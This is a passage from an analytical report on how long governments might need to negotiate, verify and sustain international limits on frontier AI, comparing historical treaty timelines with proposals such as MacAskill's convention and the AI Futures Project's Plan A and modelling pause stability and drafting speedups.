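| Stage | Ship-safety convention of 1960 | Ship security rules of 2002 | Shipping climate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Earlier convention of 1948 | IMO review from November 2001 | IMO climate strategy, 2023 |
| Bargaining | Conference ending 17 June 1960 | February to December 2002 | 2023 to April 2025; reopened December 2026 |
| Approval | In force 26 May 1965 | Adopted 12 December 2002; in force 1 July 2004 | Adoption postponed in October 2025 and again in December 2026, to October 2027 |
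| Build-up | Governments certify their own ships | Security plans for ships and ports by July 2004 | Fund not yet created |
| Revision | Six sets of amendments, 1966–1973, none in force; replaced by the 1974 convention, in force May 1980 | Changes by tacit acceptance | Weaker text under discussion before adoption |

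## How long there is to act: two proposals with timetables

A mandate to adjust limits is useful only once governments have agreed on limits. They have not done so for the most advanced AI, and two recent proposals set out how quickly they might. One allows a month to draft a whole set of treaties. In the other, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

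### Three spans of time

How long governments have can mean three things. It can mean the time left to reach an agreement before somebody gains a decisive advantage and no longer needs one, or how long the agreement then holds. It can also mean the response window, which is the time a party has to answer a breakout between detecting it and the point when it becomes decisive.

The time it takes to negotiate an agreement, the time it lasts and the time governments have to respond to a violation can differ greatly. In the Iran case, 20 months of bargaining led to a deal that the United States kept for less than 28 months. If Iran had tried to make a bomb, other governments would have had at most a year to respond.

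An estimate of the American lead in AI does not directly answer any of these questions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the country could pause by itself for roughly that long. Negotiators might have more time if both countries keep racing and neither wins, or less if the leader is close to a decisive advantage.

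### A month to write the treaties

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the month-long convention in *Idea* (2026). Forethought published it in January as unfinished work that he didn't plan to continue. Experts would first define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel would decide when AI had reached it. Benchmarks and figures on investment and economic growth would serve as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month and host the convention when AI reached the threshold. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not try to steal model weights.

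The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that existing rules barely cover. These include limits on further AI development, claims to resources in space, new weapons, and how to protect democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, as it largely did over the UN Charter.

The threshold has to come before any country is far more powerful than the others, so that threats and offers can still influence what countries do. It also has to come late enough for political leaders to believe an intelligence explosion is near, and for delegates to have much better AI help than they have now. The United States would lose little from a month's pause if its lead is much longer than a month, as MacAskill expects.

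The Chernobyl experts finished in four weeks, but they had only one subject and already had drafts. MacAskill lists about ten subjects, and people disagree deeply about some of them, such as what rights AI systems should have. He notes that most of the drafting of a new country's constitution often happens well before the convention that adopts it, and he hopes that a planned convention would give think tanks a reason to start early. If they did, most of the work would happen in the years before the pause.

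In a month, the convention could also produce only treaty texts. Even the 1963 test ban took two months to enter into force after signature, so American companies would be free to end their pause before any of the treaties were binding. MacAskill says the convention could be extended, but the proposal would be much stronger if the pause continued by default until the main treaties took effect. The United States would then need a longer lead to agree to it.

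The panel would also have little time to spare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. Because progress speeds up, AI is only halfway there after 15 months, so a panel that waited for the halfway point would have three months left.

### Plan A

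The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 it released Plan A, a year-by-year account of what it thinks the two leading AI powers should do. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Lawfare that Plan A assumes the government follows his team's advice.

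In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. Instead, the United States and China agree in 2029 to jointly control the supply of new AI chips, to find the existing ones, and to move them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, then restart in 2040.

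Plan A also includes measures in case the deal fails. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without attacking its home territory.

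The 2029 date is tight by the project's own forecasts. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that this happens before the deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure add-on processor would take two to three years. If work began in January 2027 and took one to three years, the equipment would be ready between January 2028 and January 2030.

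The bargaining would have to fit into the same two or three years, and a new American president will take office in January 2029. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. This order seems better suited to the time available, because the first step would not have to wait for a negotiation with China.

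Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, he sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many of the verification systems do not exist yet and core work on them has not started or is behind schedule. He adds that no amount of verification can explain why either state would stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

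### How long a deal has to last

Plan A has an end date partly because its supporters don't expect any deal to last. Alexander points out that the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades and the Iran deal for much less. He thinks governments should plan to get what they need from an AI agreement within ten or twenty years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university equipment, and inspectors could then no longer find every site.

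Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and their draft would prevent anyone from building it until researchers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit is a tenth of the size at which the EU normally counts a model as one of the most advanced. Training DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company had already released, took about four times the permitted number of operations.

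Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could produce stronger models within the same chip limit. Researchers' ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, so the coalition would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

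Scher and colleagues consider global membership essential because a deal between the United States and China alone would probably hold for only a couple of years before a company in a third country reached the frontier. In 2025 they believed their draft would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They conceded that the political will did not exist.

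### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan examined how long two rivals could keep a pause like Plan A's if either might cheat. In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. It advances through its own research and by copying from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Copying provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but slows down as the gap shrinks. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, not six.

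The formula treats the follower's own research as steady. Gan then lets it speed up, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. He assumes computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. It copies no faster, so its catch-up time falls by only 28 per cent, from 12 months to 8.6. If it starts cheating after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader then has less than half as long to react, even if neither country had broken the agreement or gained on the other until then.

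The rest of the model asks whether governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each country's outcome is worth 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other side catches the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

where p is the chance that the rival catches it in time. The chance has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

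If monitors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a window half as long needs twice as much monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A country will pay at most 1.5 for it, which is the difference between pausing together and racing. This gives

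27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5

and the window has to be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the two governments would no longer both agree to continue. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 on the first day, so they would never start.

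In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, if monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough, and cooperation would last until month 31.8. The agreement does not collapse at that point, but his game no longer applies, because a country that started cheating later would not catch up before the scheduled restart.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
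|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |

Gan assumes the shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous. Each government then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to spend more on monitoring.

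### What the numbers are worth

All these dates are illustrative. Gan writes that he had no evidence to guide some of the values he gives to each country's outcomes, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself. He took the six-month lead, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, so his model is not an independent check on Plan A's forecasts.

The game also leaves out much of what makes real agreements difficult. Monitors never raise a false alarm, and governments decide once and never renegotiate. Inspections use resources but expose no secrets, although Coe and Vaynman's main point about arms control was that they do. The model omits some things that make agreements easier, such as the extra reason to comply that governments have when they expect to deal with each other for decades.

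A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a weak safeguard. On Gan's figures it is high enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. By the same formula, cutting that chance to one in ten on the first day would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that fears its rival might misjudge the odds would want much more protection than the model requires.

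The result also changes if governments share the scenario's estimate of the danger, which puts the risk of catastrophe from a full-speed race between the two countries at 80 per cent. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a race. The rival would know this, so monitoring would not deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. Cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so an agreement could come too early as well as too late.

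The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Gan tried closer rivals and different stakes, and in every variant, any window that existed at the start was shorter two years later. Inspectors who were quick enough in the first year of a pause might be too slow in the third, so an agreement needs a detection standard that tightens over time.

### A year or a decade

Plan A looks worse in the model than Gan's main example. Its pause lasts 60 months instead of 36, and it deliberately lets companies in several countries reach the same level, so neither side would be clearly ahead by 2035. When countries are level, one that cheats is ahead immediately, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how big a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes a year's worth of full-speed progress, measured from the start of the takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If six months' worth is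 enough, the agreement never starts.

The AI Futures Project expects there to be far more time to respond. It estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The two estimates mostly measure different events. Gan measures when the follower passes the paused leader. His follower does its own research about as fast as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, which is close to the share of chips that Plan A expects to miss. It catches up within a year only because it can copy, and it slows down once it is ahead and has nothing left to copy. The leader would be first to surpass human scientists, in month 39.6, even if it waited the full 36 months before restarting.

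A cheat might therefore overtake a paused rival in a year but still need many years to win outright. The shorter time matters if even a small lead is useful, for example for breaking into a rival's military networks, and the longer one if only superintelligence would be decisive.

Growing computing power is also less of a problem if inspectors can see it. Gan's window shrinks because the cheating country's research capacity grows during the pause. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, a secret project has only the chips it hid at the start, and the window should stay nearly constant. The AI Futures Project wants progress to come from more chips instead of better algorithms because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. One person who worked on the scenario disagrees and would restrict the supply of chips instead, which might provide 15 to 30 years.

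The growth would matter much more if a government left the deal openly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the race could then resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A would therefore destroy the new data centres in that case, but each government would have to trust the other not to use its kill switch before then.

The project puts a secret programme's chance of victory below 10 per cent, which it considers too low to be worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain from slowing the United States even if its secret programme failed. The incentive to cheat is weaker if China slows down as much, but the objection shows why each government would want proof that the other had really paused.

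### Calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the people building the most advanced systems have also asked for more time. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and working towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Commentators were soon discussing the episode as a possible slowdown, as in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

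These two commitments are useful for detecting sudden jumps in capability, which an evaluator working inside a company could notice well before a regulator or a foreign government. They also need no ratification. But they don't limit how fast either company may go. American evaluators can't tell Beijing what it would want to know unless Washington lets them, and no Chinese company made the same promise in the exchange that ANI reported.

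In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a public statement that went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what such a ban would look like in practice.

### If progress is slower

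Forecasts of how much time is left to reach an agreement differ by decades. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose medians for such automation range from 2028 to 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

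Part of this gap comes from definitions. The institute required AI to outperform professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than automating AI research. It also said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Still, if the slower forecasters are roughly right, a deal signed in 2029 would have to last about twenty years before it faced its main test.

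The evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but this finding covers only one company, which redacted much of the evidence. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities rose at a fairly steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had come up with the questions rejected both results.

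Engineering may be a large enough part of AI research that AI could speed up the research without contributing new ideas, so the July result does not rule out an acceleration. A steady index is better evidence against an acceleration that has already spread across the industry than against one in the next two years, because companies may only recently have begun to use the models that would cause it.

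Slower progress would give governments more time to reach an agreement, but it would not make the agreement much easier to keep. When Gan doubled the length of the takeoff to 36 months, the last point at which cooperation was possible moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, because chips kept accumulating at the same rate. A three-year pause also removed less of the risk, leaving a 10.3 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3 per cent.

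MacAskill's proposal suits this uncertainty better than a fixed date does, since nobody has to pause until the panel declares that the threshold has been reached. If no explosion comes, governments will have lost little more than the cost of preparing. Work on Plan A has to start earlier, because inspectors need to know where the chips are before anyone has a reason to hide them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a register of chips and their owners would take under a year to set up. Governments could begin one without first settling which forecasters are right.

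## What the cases share and where they differ

Plan A gives the United States and China two or three years to reach a deal, and MacAskill's convention would have a month to write its treaties. The table lists 18 dated agreements and attempts alongside those timetables, with the length of each stage in months.

Preparation starts at the first dated step, which may be an earlier, weaker agreement. Bargaining ends when the parties sign or adopt a text or, if they do neither, when they settle it. Approval lasts from then until the text takes effect, and the revision column gives the time from that date to the first binding change. The last column gives the time from the start of bargaining until the arrangement began to work.

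An asterisk marks a stage that overlapped with an earlier one, a plus sign marks a stage still unfinished in early December 2026, and a dash marks a stage that never happened or has no clear date. Some entries are approximate because only the year is certain.

| Case | Preparation | Bargaining | Approval | Build-up | Revision | Talks to working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's chemical disarmament | Borrowed from an older treaty | Under 1 | 1 | 9* | Unfinished | 1 |
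| Chernobyl warning treaty | About 325 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 99 | 8 |
| UN panel on AI | About 11 | 11 | 0 | 6 | – | 17 |
| Iran nuclear deal | About 20 | 17 | 3 | 3 | – | 23 |
| Montreal Protocol | About 65 | 9 | 16 | 18 | 26 | 25 |
| Ship security rules of 2002 | 3 | 10 | 19 | 19* | – | 29 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | About 12 | About 24 | 28 | About 30 | Failed | About 52 |
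| Test ban of 1963 | 2 | 57 | 2 | – | – | 59 |
| Ship-safety convention of 1960 | About 140 | About 1 | 59 | – | 180 | About 60 |
| EU AI Act | 14 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 24* | 63 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 24 | 72 | 6 | 26* | 19* | 78 |
| Pandemic agreement | 14 | 27, annex still open | 18+ | – | – | 46+ |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | About 15 | About 25 | 31+ | – | – | About 56+ |
| Shipping climate plan | – | About 21, then reopened | 20+* | – | – | About 41+ |
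| US–China channel for AI incidents | 28 | Under 1 | 0 | 2+ | – | 2+ |
| Autonomous weapons | About 150+ | – | – | – | – | – |
| Baruch Plan | 2 | 6, no agreement | – | – | – | Never |

### Where the time went

The twelve finished cases took between 1 and 78 months to get from the first talks to a working arrangement, with a median of 27 months. If AI task horizons double every four months, they would double almost seven times in that median period.

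The Syrian plan, the Chernobyl warning treaty, the hotline and the UN panel each took less than 20 months. None needed a new inspectorate, and none can punish a violation without a further decision by another body. The Iran deal, the Montreal Protocol, the ship security rules and the EU AI Act all carry serious consequences for violations, and they took 23, 25, 29 and 63 months respectively. The first four were therefore faster partly because they imposed lighter obligations.

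The slow cases were delayed at different stages. Bargaining took 57 of the 59 months for the test ban and 72 of the 78 for the missile treaty. The 1960 ship-safety convention was agreed at a short conference, but governments then took almost five years to accept it. For the EU AI Act, bargaining took about half the time, and a waiting period chosen by lawmakers took more than a third. A better drafting tool would not have sped up the ship-safety convention and would have saved little time on the test ban, whose final text took ten days.

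Early preparation helped the quick cases, but it doesn't produce an agreement by itself. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The number of parties also matters, and trade talks give better evidence on this because there are so many of them. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose used news archives to time the negotiations behind 88 regional trade agreements signed between 1988 and 2009, from the day governments announced talks to the day they reached a deal. The average was 28 months. In their model, doubling the number of partners lowers the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36 per cent, and including partners from different regions halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

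Countries that exported more to one another did not finish negotiating sooner, which is a little surprising, since they seem to have more to gain. High stakes may make each side demand more as well as increase its interest in a deal.

World trade rounds also suggest that agreement takes longer with more parties, though there have been few rounds. In 1947, 23 countries agreed on 45,000 tariff cuts in six months. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took 91 months. The Doha Round, with 153, had gone on for more than ten years without a result when Moser and Rose wrote in 2012. A deal between the United States and China would have the advantage of involving only two parties, but they are in different regions and would be restraining some of their most valuable companies.

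### What faster drafting could save

Suppose a share p of the total time is work that AI does k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then goes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster processor can help when part of a program can't use it.

The Chernobyl warning treaty entered into force 184 days after the accident. Of those days, 86 passed between the IAEA board's call for experts and the end of the experts' session. Counting all 86 as drafting gives a share of 47 per cent, so p = 0.5 is a generous assumption.

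The pandemic agreement is the slow example. If it keeps to the pace of WHO's tobacco convention, it will enter into force in early 2029, about 86 months after the December 2021 decision to negotiate. Nobody has measured how much of that time is drafting. A quarter would be 21 months, which seems ample given that a small team cut the text from 100 pages to 23 in under four weeks. The last row doubles the share for readers who find a quarter too low.

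| Case | Total in months | Assumed p | Drafting 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl warning treaty | 6 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Pandemic agreement | 86 | 0.25 | 72 | 67 | 65 |
| Pandemic agreement, higher share | 86 | 0.5 | 57 | 47 | 43 |

If drafting were ten times as fast, the warning treaty would be completed 1.8 times as fast overall and the pandemic agreement 1.3 times as fast. Further improvements would add very little. Going from ten times as fast to instant drafting would save the pandemic agreement about two months, or four with the higher estimate of drafting's share of the total time. At least for drafting, this weakens the optimists' hope that negotiating tools will keep up with dangerous AI because both improve together.

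The time AI leaves for an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He also notes that builders plan to finish the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre in 12 months. In Gan's main example, two rivals have less than a year to respond to cheating. A narrow duty to warn, drafted with AI help, would fit within any of these periods. The pandemic agreement would still take more than five years, or almost 17 doublings of the task horizon.

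A deal has longer if it must be in force before AI fully automates AI research. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation is the end of 2028, about 25 months from early December 2026. A negotiation as long as the pandemic one could meet that date only if drafting took up at least 71 per cent of it and AI did all the drafting instantly.

AI would make the most difference to negotiations of medium length. A negotiation that began now and took the median 27 months would end in early 2029, just too late. If drafting took up 30 per cent of that time and AI made it ten times as fast, the negotiation would take 20 months and finish in mid-2028. This assumes that the preparation is already complete, which it isn't for limits on AI.

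### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds the parts as if each had to finish before the next could start. Governments can save time by running them in parallel, with or without AI. Reagan ordered the missile inspectorate created in January 1988, more than four months before the treaty took effect. If he had waited until then, and the agency had needed the same five and a half months to get ready, inspectors would have reached Moscow in November instead of July. Overlap can also make AI less useful, because speeding up one task doesn't shorten the whole process if a parallel task still takes as long as the first one used to.

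AI could speed up research on verification as well as drafting, which would make p larger. It might also lead to new negotiations, an effect the formula leaves out. Scher and Thiergart think that good verification methods could prompt governments to negotiate, as they have before. If a reliable way to check a rival's data centres arrived two years earlier than expected, it could start talks that would otherwise not have begun. But they also warn that some methods, such as tracking existing chips, need "serial time", because some steps must happen one after another however many people are working. Even if AI researchers can write ten designs at once, engineers still have to build a device, watch it fail and change it.

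Negotiators spend much of the bargaining period waiting for positions to change, as in the 16-month gap in the missile talks, and this is the main reason to doubt that p is high. Producing a draft sooner also saves no time if delegations hold out until a fixed final session, as they did in the pandemic talks.

Helping small delegations follow more of a negotiation may not speed up approval either. The political scientists Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 treaties and found that governments that took part in the talks were more likely to sign the result but no quicker to ratify it, because domestic politics mattered more at that stage. They think diplomats who helped write a text feel bound to support it. If so, a government that sent an AI delegate instead of a person might lose some of that commitment.

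### Whether treaties work

Reaching an agreement quickly helps little if the agreement changes nothing. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic attempt to measure the effects of treaties across fields. They went through more than 24,000 records, found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security mostly had no measurable effect.

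In those other fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries also tended to achieve less, perhaps because each country's objections further weakened the text.

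The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result. It was associated with poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for the review, had listed enforcement among the comparisons to make, so the enforcement result did not come from searching the data for patterns. The result is still a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. In that case, adding a penalty clause to an unpopular treaty would do less than the figures suggest.

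The review's evidence also has gaps. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, according to Nautilus' interview with Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?* Many treaties have not been rigorously studied, which doesn't mean they failed. To compare very different outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect can get a high score if the dataset is very large, and economists have far more data on trade flows than anyone has on wars that did not happen.

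The finding on oversight matters for AI because it seems to contradict the history of arms control, where inspections made agreements possible, but the two can be reconciled. Much treaty oversight consists of governments reporting on themselves, and there are few agreements with real inspections to study. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts just over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules and only two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War. One of those two, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

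*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA and the OPCW must leave enforcement to the UN Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria. A new AI agency with the same design would have oversight but no enforcement powers of its own, and Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement helped while oversight did not.

Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's own summary, reports that studies found the largest effects at signature, much smaller ones at ratification and none at entry into force. If most of a treaty's benefit comes from signing, long delays in ratification matter less than the table implies. States did promise to follow the Chernobyl warning rules before the treaty bound them. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, which would make signing look more effective than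 it is. Inspectors normally can't enter a country on the basis of a signature alone, so entry into force would probably matter much more for an AI treaty that depends on inspection.

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared since 2022. The nearest later evidence concerns organisations instead of treaty texts. In a 2026 article, *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt compared ratings of six international environmental organisations with air pollution in the countries they served from 2008 to 2018. When an organisation performed better, fine-particle pollution in those countries fell. The effect was small, with the predicted level falling from 26.3 at the worst rating to about 25.5 at the best, or 3 per cent.

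Böhmelt checked in several ways whether greener countries simply join better organisations, but he grants that these checks can't settle the question of cause. The organisations that did best had more money and more freedom from their member governments. That is a reason to take the build-up stage seriously, and faster drafting provides neither money nor independence.

### How choosing the cases distorts the comparison

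The 18 cases are not a random sample. The list includes the Syrian and Chernobyl agreements because they were quick, the pandemic and weapons talks because they were slow, and the AI rules because of their subject. A single quick case is enough to show that governments can sometimes agree within months, but not how often they do, and the median of 27 months applies only to this list.

The list probably makes diplomacy look faster than it is. In nine of the twelve finished cases, bargaining took less than the 28-month average that Moser and Rose found for trade deals. Their average is itself too low as a guide to negotiations in general, because they counted only signed agreements and so left out talks that collapsed or are still going.

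People arguing for a position often choose their examples in the same way. In about 2010 the American government opposed a copyright treaty for people with disabilities, arguing that treaties take too long. KEI, an advocacy group that wanted the treaty, listed earlier treaties on similar subjects and found that most had taken less than four years to write and many less than two. It noted that the list included only successful negotiations. Governments adopted the treaty KEI wanted, for people who are blind or have trouble reading print, in June 2013. That was 49 months after Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay had submitted a draft, longer than any negotiation on KEI's list.

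People also forget negotiations that fail. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes talks on a plastics treaty that broke down for a second time in August 2025, after 12 days without progress on the text. Including the plastics talks in an account of environmental treaties would make the Montreal Protocol look less typical.

Claims about crises have the same weakness. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. Anyone who looks back from a successful institution will usually find a crisis before it. Testing the claim would require starting from crises, including those like Three Mile Island that led to no treaty, and counting how many produced an institution.

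The bias also affects the speed-up calculation. The parties to finished agreements turned out to want a deal, so they probably spent a larger share of their time working on the text. Stalled talks consist mostly of waiting. A value of p taken from successes will therefore be too high for a new negotiation whose outcome is unknown, especially one between two rivals who have not yet decided that they want limits on AI.

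A better comparison would start from a complete list of proposals, such as every treaty or amendment put to one UN agency over 30 years, and follow each until governments adopted or dropped it. Haftel and Thompson did this for the ratification of investment treaties. Doing the same for whole negotiations would be harder, because proposals that never reached a first meeting leave few recorded dates.
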